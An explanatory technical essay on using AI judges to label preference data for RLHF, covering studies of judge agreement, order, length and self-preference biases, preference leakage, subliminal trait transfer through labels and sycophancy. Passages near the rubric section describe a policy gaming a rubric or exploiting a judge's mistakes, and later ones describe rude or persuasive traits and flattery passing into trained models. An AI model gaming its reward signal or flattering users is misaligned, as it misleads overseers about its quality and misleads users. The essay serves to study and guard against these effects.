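Crowdworkers rated the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But when Anthropic collected the human labels, it had asked only for the more harmless response, which rewarded evasion. For the final evaluation, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels was therefore judged by a standard that its labels hadn't followed, so the result isn't a clean comparison of human and AI labellers.

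Training for too long on the AI labels made the model too harsh, or led it to tell people who had sent provocative prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreactions seemed to help.

**UltraFeedback** gives the judge much more to read. For each criterion, Cui and colleagues described what every score from 1 to 5 meant. They showed GPT-4 all four responses at once, so that it would apply the same standard to each, and required a reason for every score. They drew the responses from 17 models, including strong and weak models from the same families. They did this to stop any one writing style from always belonging to the better response, a problem Curci and colleagues later found with fixed pairs of models.

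Three students checked GPT-4's verdicts on 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from evaluation sets. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with each other about 56%. Ties counted as a separate verdict, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority verdict 69% of the time, which suggests that many of its disagreements with individual students came from noise in their labels.

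GPT-4 was a worse judge of reasoning questions, including maths and code. It gave the model under test more losses and fewer ties than the students did. When an expert worked out the right answers, the results closely matched the students' verdicts. The sample was small, and the published percentages would fit as few as 19 questions.

Scoring four criteria may not be much better than asking for one overall score. Reward models trained on a mixture of datasets predicted 71.0% of human labels when the UltraFeedback portion used scores on the four criteria, and 69.9% when it used overall scores. Most of the difference came from one of the four test sets. GPT-4 also saw the responses together when it scored the criteria, but one at a time when it gave overall scores, which may explain the gain.

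**Tülu 3** updated UltraFeedback's pool of models and added comparisons in which its own SFT model wrote one of the two responses. It averaged GPT-4o's four scores for each response, then took the response with the highest average as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. With the first run's scores in the sky example, this method would have paired A with B or D two times out of three.

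For 19,890 of Tülu 3's 271,409 comparisons, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its requirements, such as a word limit. A response to the easier prompt then became the rejected response to the original one. GPT-4o didn't have to judge these comparisons because the team knew in advance which requirement the rejected response should break.

A high score from GPT-4o didn't mean that a response had followed its instructions. The developers made about 66,000 comparisons from prompts with requirements that a program could check, and the chosen response met those requirements in only about 26,000. But using only these verified comparisons brought little benefit, and the final dataset kept the unverified version. This fits the earlier evidence that training can work when the chosen response is flawed, as long as the rejected one is worse.

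The choice of judge made little difference to Tülu 3's benchmark scores. The developers had five models label responses to the same 10,000 prompts, then trained a separate model on each set of labels. The average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as the judge, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6, the lowest of the five, with Llama 3.1 70B. Developers have released models trained specifically as judges, such as Prometheus, but Lambert finds that documented training recipes rarely use them. He thinks a team generally needs its own judge only if the task depends on a lot of private information.

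### Which models use AI-labelled comparisons

According to Lambert, Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models. Most of the other models Lambert documents as using AI feedback for preference training are open, including Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. NVIDIA mixes human comparisons with AI feedback for several models, including Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron-Cascade and Llama-Nemotron.

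Olmo 3's comparisons came from two methods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 pairs, with responses from a pool of 23 open models, and that another 125,000 pairs always prefer Qwen3 32B's response over Qwen3 0.6B's. *Olmo 3* reports that the judged pairs needed a deliberate gap in quality, and that they complemented the pairs with a fixed preference.

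Lambert writes that the leading commercial labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI-labelled data performs about as well.

### A direct test against human labels

Lee and colleagues tested AI labels more directly than Anthropic had. They took existing comparisons of Reddit summaries and of chat responses from HH-RLHF, and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model from 2023, relabel the same responses. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a separate copy of the same small policy, PaLM 2 XS.

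People ranked the finished policies' responses on the summary and helpfulness tasks. For harmlessness, they judged each response separately as harmless or harmful. The last column shows estimates of what the results would have been if the responses had been equally long.

| Measure | Result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat SFT | 73% | 61% |
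| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels beat SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

Human and AI labels worked about equally well for summaries and helpfulness. Correcting for length removed more than half of the advantage over the SFT summaries for both kinds of labels.

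The AI labels' advantage on harmlessness may come more from HH-RLHF's labels favouring evasive replies than from a general weakness in human annotators. PaLM 2 was asked which response was more harmful, which is much closer to what the final evaluators had to decide.

PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on 78% of the pairs of summaries, while people agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. This comparison may favour the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs for which the human annotator had been confident, and these were probably easier. With the best prompts, it agreed with the human labels on 69% of pairs for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

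Spending more computation on each label didn't always help. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. But sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement, to 72.8% in the worst case. Worked examples helped only for harmlessness, and eight of them reduced agreement on summaries to 69.8%.

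It isn't clear how much these differences in agreement matter for the policy. When Lee and colleagues trained policies on labels from the simplest and the best summary prompts, people preferred the policy from the best prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. That is a large effect for a 1.9-point difference in agreement, and it comes from only two policies. Their reward model results suggest that such differences matter little. The reward model trained on human labels predicted new human labels for summaries 79% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74% of the time, yet the resulting policies were equally good.

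Training on both sets of labels did no better than training on human labels alone. The combined policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained only on human labels, and people showed no clear preference between the two in direct comparisons. Lee and colleagues tried only one way of mixing the labels. They suggest using AI labels first and then human labels on the improved policy, or collecting far more AI labels than human ones.

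These experiments used a small policy from 2023 and short tasks, where a person could usually spot a bad response by reading it. The human labels also came from existing datasets, so the experiments don't show how AI labels would compare with careful new labels from experts.

### Evidence from harder tasks

Lambert writes that no study has focused on the balance between human and AI labels for RLHF across a broader range of tasks. Newer studies of difficult tasks mostly test the judges themselves. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, compared their own small reward model with two popular judges from 2024. JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to difficult problems, including programming tasks, so random guessing would score 50%.

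| Judge or reward model | Arena users' votes | Checkable answers | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |

GPT-4o judged Arena users' preferences reasonably well, but it was wrong 40% of the time on JudgeBench. Google's much older judge was wrong on 22% of its confident summary pairs. The small reward model did better than both large judges, so a general-purpose model isn't necessarily the best labeller available. The reward model had also learned from AI labels, but those labels were guided by comparisons that people had checked.

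Judges have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures aren't a reason to avoid using a current model to judge maths or code. They show that a judge's good results on chat are weak evidence of how well it will judge difficult problems. If a program can check the answer, it is a better labeller than any of these judges.

*TIGER* (2026) studies rating research ideas, a hard task with no answer that a program could check. The researchers collected ratings from two people with PhDs and three language models, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences on new queries 9.0 percentage points more accurately than the one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 12.5). The equivalent gap for Gemini 3.7 Flash's preferences was 8.4 points.

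So current judges differ on which research ideas they rate highly, and changing the judge also changes what the policy learns. Tülu 3's five judges seemed nearly interchangeable, but most of its benchmarks use questions with right answers, so they wouldn't show a difference in taste.

Before using a judge for expert work, a team can test it on the experts' own choices. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) did this with pairs of AI-generated hypotheses that scientists had scored differently, counting how often each judge or reward model picked the one the scientists preferred. Leaving out ties makes the test easier, so a team should also check how often the judge gives a strong preference when the experts have none.

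### When the judge is no stronger than the policy

An AI judge doesn't have to write better answers than the policy, because it only has to recognise the better of two. A model can often recognise mistakes that it still makes. In Constitutional AI, the judge came from the same series of models as the policy. The principle in its prompt told it to consider harm, which it could already recognise fairly well but didn't reliably avoid when writing.

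Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing their large judge with PaLM 2 XS, a model the same size as the policy. The small judge agreed with confident human labels on only 62.7% of summaries. If its errors were random, each label would contain about a fifth as much information as one from the large judge. Yet the policy trained on these labels beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large judge. After the correction for length, both policies won 59% of the time.

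The number of labels probably explains much of this. The summary dataset contained about 92,000 comparisons, enough for many random errors to cancel out. The reward model trained on the small judge's labels correctly predicted 66.4% of human labels, more than the judge itself did, and this figure was not limited to pairs on which the annotator was confident.

Collecting more labels doesn't cancel errors that the judge shares with the policy. If both models have learned the false claim that the sky reflects the sea, the judge may reward response C every time. A judge of the same strength as the policy is therefore better suited to assessing tone, relevance and instruction following than facts that the policy hasn't learned. Many judges also favour responses from their own model, which is a particular risk when the policy and judge are closely related.

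A team can reduce the problem by giving the judge evidence that the policy doesn't have, such as a reference answer, search results or the output of the code being judged. The judge then only has to check a response against the evidence, which is much easier than knowing the answer. A team with two models of clearly different quality can avoid using a judge altogether by using Geng and colleagues' fixed pairs.

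### Scoring responses during training

A judge can also score the policy's responses while the policy is training, without producing any comparisons. Lee and colleagues asked a judge to rate each response from 1 to 10. They took the probability P(i) that it gave to each number and calculated the average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a 20% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers converted this to a scale from −1 to 1 and used it as the reward, without a separate reward model.

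For summaries, this policy beat the SFT model 74% of the time, or 65% after correction for length. The policy that learned from the same small judge through a reward model beat the SFT model 68% of the time, or 59% after the correction. When people compared the two policies, they preferred the one trained on direct scores 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction. On helpfulness, the policy trained on direct scores beat the SFT model 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model.

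Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. A reward model trained on the judge's labels loses some of the judge's knowledge, and it becomes outdated as the policy changes. Using the judge to score every new response directly avoids both problems.

The drawback is that the judge has to run throughout training. Labelling 92,000 comparisons in both orders takes about 184,000 judgments. Google's training runs made eight passes through roughly 117,000 posts, which would take more than 900,000 judgments. A team that labels comparisons once can therefore use a larger judge for the same compute.

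A rubric is a written list of criteria for one prompt, and the judge checks each response against it. A judge asked only for a score from 1 to 10 has to choose its own criteria. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can't check, and reports meaningful improvements in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

Language models usually write the rubrics as well. In one set of instructions that Lambert reproduces, the model receives a science question and an ideal answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Essential, important and optional criteria have weights from 1 to 5, while common mistakes have a weight of −1 or −2. Writing a rubric for every prompt is expensive, so teams often start from a general rubric for each subject.

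For the question about the sky, an invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has exactly two sentences | 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses words a ten-year-old would know | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claims that the sky reflects the sea | −2 | No | No | Yes | No |
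| Total out of 13 | | 13 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The rubric separates A from B by 5 points, while the four general criteria had left them too close to use. But C still gets 6 points out of 13 even though its explanation is false. A team may want to give a score of zero to any response that fails an essential criterion, so that other criteria can't make up for the failure. One of Lambert's examples marks some criteria as hard rules and others as principles, to show which have priority.

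A policy can also learn to satisfy a rubric without writing a good answer. If the rubric rewards mentioning five facts, the policy may list them without connecting them. Criteria about overall quality help, but they bring back the vague judgments the rubric was supposed to replace.

When the judge only scores responses during training, the team has no dataset to inspect beforehand, so it can't count how often the longer response wins, remove suspicious labels or reuse the data for DPO. The team should save a random sample of responses and scores from every stage of training and have people judge some of the responses. If the judge's scores keep rising while people see no improvement, the policy is probably exploiting the judge's mistakes, and the team should stop training and change the judge or its instructions.

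## Biases and hidden signals in AI-labelled preferences

A team can find some of an AI judge's biases by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the two responses, and checking whether the verdict changes. Others show up only when the team compares the judge's verdicts with those of other judges or people.

### Order

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, and showed them each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, 24% to 53% of their verdicts changed with the order. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports higher rates for long texts, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three smaller judges.

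| Judge | Material | Pairs where the order changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, best case | News summaries | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, worst case | News summaries | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | Long texts (MA) | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Long texts (WP-Bench) | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Pairs of answers | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | Pairs of answers | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | Pairs of answers | 76% |

A judge that chose at random would change its verdict on half of the pairs when the responses were swapped, so a rate near 50% could mean either indecision or bias. The direction of the changes distinguishes the two, because a random judge would pick the first response in both orders about as often as the second. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) found an even stronger lean in Claude Haiku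 4.5, which picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more balanced, with counts of 68 and 38, respectively.

The direction of a judge's bias can change with the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues also tried placing the article after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards whichever summary was next to the article.

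Order matters most when the responses are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested judges on texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and most of the inconsistent verdicts came on pairs that the teachers' rankings placed close together. This may be why Claude Haiku 4.5 looked much better in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with expert verdicts. An unbiased judge would favour one position 50% of the time. Haiku scored 54%, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost exactly 50% and Qwen 3 8B 69%. A team therefore needs to measure this bias on its own data.

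Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts each time it received the same prompt (test–retest reliability above 0.95), so repeating the prompt wouldn't have revealed its position bias.

Judging both orders and discarding the conflicting pairs removes the lean, but some arbitrary labels survive. Suppose a judge can't tell two responses apart and picks the second one with probability q. It names the same response in both orders with probability

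2q(1 − q)

If q is 50%, the filter keeps half of these pairs, and their labels are no better than coin tosses. If q is 90%, it keeps only 18%. The filter therefore removes more bad labels from a judge with a strong lean than from one that guesses evenly.

Letting the judge declare a tie reduces the guessing. Zarei and colleagues combined an "Equal" option with instructions to assess each criterion before choosing, and order-dependent outcomes fell by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. They measured only consistency, so it isn't clear whether the new verdicts match people's more closely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes another approach: training the judge with rewards for verdicts that are correct and stay the same in either order.

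### Length

In the same experiment on news summaries, the longer summary at first won 74% of the pairs with a clear winner. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. A longer summary can include more of the article, so some of this preference may have been justified.

Zarei and colleagues then asked for summaries a tenth as long as the article. GLM-4.5-Air's first draft came within 10% of the target length for only 7% of the articles, and the best model's did for 60%. So they used a program to count the words, give the model the size of its error and prompt a rewrite until the summary fitted. After that, the longer summary was preferred in 57% of the pairs, and the preferred summaries were about one word longer on average.

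A word limit suits summaries, but it works less well for a general dataset, where some questions need longer answers than others. A team can instead sample several responses to each prompt and pair two of similar length. This keeps length from swaying the judge, but it also removes pairs that could have taught the policy when a short answer is enough.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the difference in length between two answers had a correlation of about 0.01 or less with the verdicts of each of their 21 judges, compared with 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. Judges may have improved, and length may matter less for chat answers than for summaries. But the MT-Bench figures are suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would usually produce somewhat larger correlations. The way the study combined the two orders may have cancelled out part of the effect, so this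 result isn't a good reason for a team to skip its own check.

### The judge's own answers

A judge may also prefer responses that it wrote itself. How often it picks them is weak evidence of bias, because a strong model's responses may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge with a panel of three other models. It measured self-preference as the win rate the judge gave its own responses minus the win rate the panel gave them. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and the 14B version scored 2.1, which suggests that small models favour their own responses far more than large ones do.

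A model can also appear to prefer its own responses because it is a poor judge. Suppose a tiny model's responses should win 8% of comparisons, but the model judges so badly that it picks at random. It will give its own responses a 50% win rate, so its measured self-preference will be 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this kind of explanation:

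1. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and recorded the probability that the judge picked its own answer anyway.
2. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and asked the judge again.
3. They subtracted the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

| Judge | Task | Picked its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
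|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General instructions | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Maths | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

GPT-4 picked its own worse summary about half the time, but it picked other models' worse summaries 67% of the time. Across 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after a control that replaced the judge's answers with other models' answers. The share was higher on the kinds of task that preference data usually covers, at about 21% for general instructions and 32% for questions about common misconceptions. If some of the replacement answers came from the judge's own model family, the control may also have hidden a preference for that family's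 style.

A judge that picks its own bad answers because it can't detect the errors will also pick other models' bad answers, so a team needs a better judge. Keeping the judge's own responses out of the comparisons only fixes the remaining tenth or fifth.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found larger effects, but in both directions. They asked 20 models to compare responses that two stronger judges had scored as nearly equal. Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response in both presentation orders 74% of the time, and picked a response from an arbitrary third model 43% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%.

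The baseline averages over many third models, so it can't separate a judge's preference for its own work from a preference for the style it writes in. A judge that rates bullet points highly and also uses them will appear to prefer its own work. The scores also depend on what the two stronger judges rated as equal. Even so, differences this large are a good reason to test a particular judge instead of assuming that all judges favour their own work.

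Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the judge pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority. For four of the models that favoured themselves, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of this came from LongCat, where it fell by 70%. For the other three, it fell by less than 20% on average.

Style probably explains much of a judge's preference for its own responses. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same lively style, the self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The rewriting hardly changed the content, so the preference must have been partly due to style. Style is harder to test than order because the rewriting model has its own style, which may also affect the judge's choice. A team that uses this method should have people check a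 sample of the rewritten responses to confirm that the claims haven't changed.

### Preference leakage

A separate judge can still be biased if the policy has learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour models trained on data that they or a related model generated. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small models against each other.

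The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. For each student in a pair, it is

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

and the researchers average this over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins, every student averages 50% over the two judges and the score is 24%.

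With Mistral 7B as the student, GPT-4o and Gemini produced a score of 23.6%, and Llama and Gemini 16.4%. GPT-4o and Llama produced a score of about zero, so the problem doesn't affect every pair of judges. Li and colleagues then varied the setup for GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Setup | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
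| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant member of the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs of responses, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to AI labelling. A score of 5.2% means that a teacher gives its own student about 52.6% of the wins. This advantage is small, but it could account for the improvements of a point or two that developers often publish. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and a version of GPT-4 grades AlpacaEval 2, so developers who train on the first and report results on the second may be overstating their progress.

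When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own student's answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing. But the answers do differ recognisably between the three groups of students, because a small classifier could tell the groups apart 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

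Changing the judge's instructions worked less well. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4's errors favoured that response by 17.8 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced the bias to 15.6, while paraphrasing the responses raised it to 18.7. Adjusting the scores using a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

The simplest protection is to label the training data with one model family and grade the finished model with another. This requires knowing where the data came from, because a public dataset may contain responses from a model that learned from the judge. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of such data, with no safe threshold.

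### AI preferences and upvotes

An AI judge's taste can differ from people's in ways that aren't tied to any particular model's answers. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level, and had another model score the real and AI answers for logic, emotional appeal and memorable wording.

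When the models aimed for more votes, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable wording, and slightly less explicit logic. The models were also poor at ranking real answers to the same question. The average rank correlation with votes was 0.18 for Claude, close to zero for Llama and negative for DeepSeek and ChatGPT. A simple predictor using the scores for logic, emotion and wording reached 0.36.

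Votes show what readers rewarded in public, which isn't the same as what was true or useful to them. Someone with a leaking boiler may upvote a joke but follow the advice in a duller answer below it. Votes also depend on who wrote an answer and when. Ranking answers within each question corrects for the question's popularity, but early answers still have more time to collect votes.

In a direct comparison in the same study, a hundred annotators saw AI answers next to matched real ones and said which they would like or endorse. They chose the unedited AI answer 60% of the time, even though they considered the real answer more human-like in 93% of the pairs. So the gap between AI preferences and votes doesn't show that judges are wrong about which of two answers people would pick, but it suggests that training on AI labels could push a policy towards thorough, carefully argued answers where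 readers would prefer something livelier. A company that cares about engagement should test this with its own users, while remembering that an answer can be engaging because it flatters them.

### Traits that pass through labels alone

All the biases described so far leave traces that a careful reader could find in the data. A judge might also transmit a trait that is unrelated to anything in the responses. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pick up another model's favourite animal by training on number sequences the other model had written, an effect they called subliminal learning. Two studies from 2026 examined whether the judge's choices alone can have the same effect.

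Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B:

1. The student, which had no special instructions, received a short list of numbers and wrote five possible continuations.
2. The judge received a system prompt saying that it loved cats. The researchers calculated how likely each continuation was under this prompt, compared with a neutral one.
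3. The continuation whose likelihood rose most became the chosen response, and the one whose likelihood rose least became the rejected response.
4. The student trained on these pairs with DPO, then answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal.

As a check, another copy of the student was trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The table shows how the preference for the judge's animal changed compared with a control.

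| Judge's animal | Original labels | Reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The student had generated all the numbers itself, so the preference for cats or lions can only have come from the labels. Filtering the data for animal names would have found nothing.

But teams don't normally use a judge this way. Subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything that would ordinarily affect the judge's choice and leaves only the effect of the cat prompt. The researchers also tried a more ordinary judge that read two lists and named the one it preferred. When only the system prompt biased this judge, the student trained on the original labels usually showed less preference for the animal than the one trained on reversed labels. When the researchers instead used a judge trained to prefer the animal,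 the results varied by animal, and for cats they were still almost all in the wrong direction.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the effect in a standard reinforcement learning method. The student model made eight attempts at each prompt, and the algorithm made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and they wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's own base model, told or trained to love one animal. Its score was the likelihood it gave to each list, without subtracting a neutral judge's score. Kim and Choi ran each experiment again with a different animal, such as a tiger instead of an elephant, and compared the two students.

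They established transfer in 17 of 48 settings, always towards the judge's animal. The explanation is that a single training step changes the student's preference by roughly

learning rate × sum over all attempts of (relative score × pull)

The pull of an attempt is how much the student's preference for the animal rises when that attempt becomes more likely. Judges of invented words slightly favoured lists containing the letters of their animal's name, and each judge of numbers slightly favoured either larger or smaller ones. The student's preference for the animal grows if the favoured lists have a positive pull, but even a strong preference in the judge has no effect on the student if those lists have no pull.

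The pull depends on the student's own weights, which probably explains why changing the judge mattered so much. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting with a judge from the other model family, nor in 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which came from the student's own family. These larger judges' animal preferences still affected their scores, but the judges favoured different lists.

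The shifts were also small. In the 17 settings, the odds of one animal's name against the other's differed by 2% to 18% between the paired students. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in 12 settings and saw a change in two, which could easily be due to chance given the number of tests.

They then tested more worrying traits, with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Transfer appeared at some point during training in seven of 12 settings. By the end it was present in six, and in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. The largest shift in the choices implied by the student's probabilities was about one percentage point.

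Both studies show that a trait can pass through scores or labels with no visible sign in the text. They are weak evidence of danger in ordinary AI labelling, where the judge gives written verdicts on meaningful responses and often comes from a different model family than the policy. However, the models were very small, and transfer from other judges may have gone undetected. Using the policy's own base model as the judge seems riskiest, especially if the training rewards come directly from the judge's likelihoods. A team can avoid this by choosing a judge from another family, which also protects against self-preference.

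### When every label has the same mistake

A common myth believed by one of 40 human annotators affects about a fortieth of the labels, but if a single AI judge labels the dataset and treats the myth as true, every relevant label may be wrong. The mistake then spreads to every model trained on the dataset. Later checks can also miss it if they use a reward model trained on the same labels, as happened with UltraFeedback.

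A single AI judge can also erase disagreement from the labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer chatty ones. Labels from many people will split roughly 60 to 40, and the reward model will learn a small difference in reward between the two styles. A judge that mildly favours concise answers may choose them every time, and the reward model will then learn a much larger difference. Using the judge's probabilities as labels would help only if they matched the actual split among people, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

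The evidence that AI labels reduce diversity in trained models is still indirect. The student models in Li and colleagues' experiment recognisably resembled their teacher, but most of the resemblance came from copying its answers. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both, possibly because the models had started to write more alike. Neither experiment measured whether the models expressed a narrower range of views.

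Mixing judges from different families should dilute biases that only one of them has. Some models favour their own responses and others disfavour them, so a mixed panel would cancel part of this bias. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a smaller share of data from any one model means less leakage.

Mixing judges doesn't help with habits they share. Models from all four families in Zhang and colleagues' study added explicit logic when they aimed for votes. All four judges in Zarei and colleagues' study leaned towards the second summary when the summaries came before the article. A larger panel would have repeated that bias, while swapping the order of the summaries would have exposed it. Norman and colleagues' results might also reflect shared taste. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, their 21 judges ranged from 65% to 96% accuracy. On MT-Bench, where experts gave their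 preferences, all 21 agreed with the experts between 79% and 85% of the time. The strongest judges may have reached the limit set by disagreement among the experts, or they may all misjudge the same answers.

Filtering has a similar weakness. Swapping the order, repeating the question and dropping pairs on which judges disagree all remove uncertain labels, but they don't remove confident errors that every judge makes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10% of pairs, and only 1.5% of the labels on which all three agree are wrong. If they all make the same mistake on 10% of pairs and otherwise err independently, the majority is wrong slightly more often, on 13% of pairs, but 14% of the labels on which all three agree are wrong.

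Teams tend to send people the pairs on which their judges disagree, but these contain few of the shared errors. They should also have people carefully check a random sample of the unanimous pairs. In a sample of 200, about 3 labels would be wrong if the judges' errors were independent, compared with about 28 given the shared errors in this example. If the judges do share errors, adding another similar model won't fix them, and the judges will need outside evidence, such as a reference answer.

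## Combining human and AI labels

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. If so, a team can collect many AI labels to keep the noise down and use a smaller number of human labels to measure and remove the AI labels' bias.

In a small example from *Judging the Judges* (2026) that fits the rule, two people and five AI judges compared the same 30 pairs of responses, each with one response formatted in Markdown and one in plain prose. The people chose the formatted response 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it almost every time. With so few verdicts, the human figure could be off by about 13 points, but the gap would still be large.

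People share some of the AI judges' biases, though. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favoured agreeable responses about as much as people did, and that AI judges favoured flattery and vagueness even more than people did. People also tend to favour longer responses, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight bias. But in one study the paper cites, balancing the lengths to remove the length bias lowered a reward model's accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people did want the longer response.

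Flattery is particularly hard to balance out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the bias favours whichever view the prompt expresses, so including prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't cancel it. But its strength and direction depend on who labels the data and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that labels in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF often favour responses that validate the user, while those in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, often penalise them.

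This limits what human labels can fix, because the methods below move AI labels closer to human ones and so also copy any biases in the human labels. If people and the AI judge favour flattery equally, comparing their labels won't reveal the bias.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a team wants to know how often people would choose the longer of two equally good answers. An AI judge labels 40,000 such pairs and picks the longer answer in 60% of them. People then label a random 400 of the pairs. On those 400, the judge picked the longer answer 61% of the time and people picked it 51% of the time. The team subtracts the difference from the judge's overall figure:

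corrected estimate = 60% − (61% − 51%) = 50%

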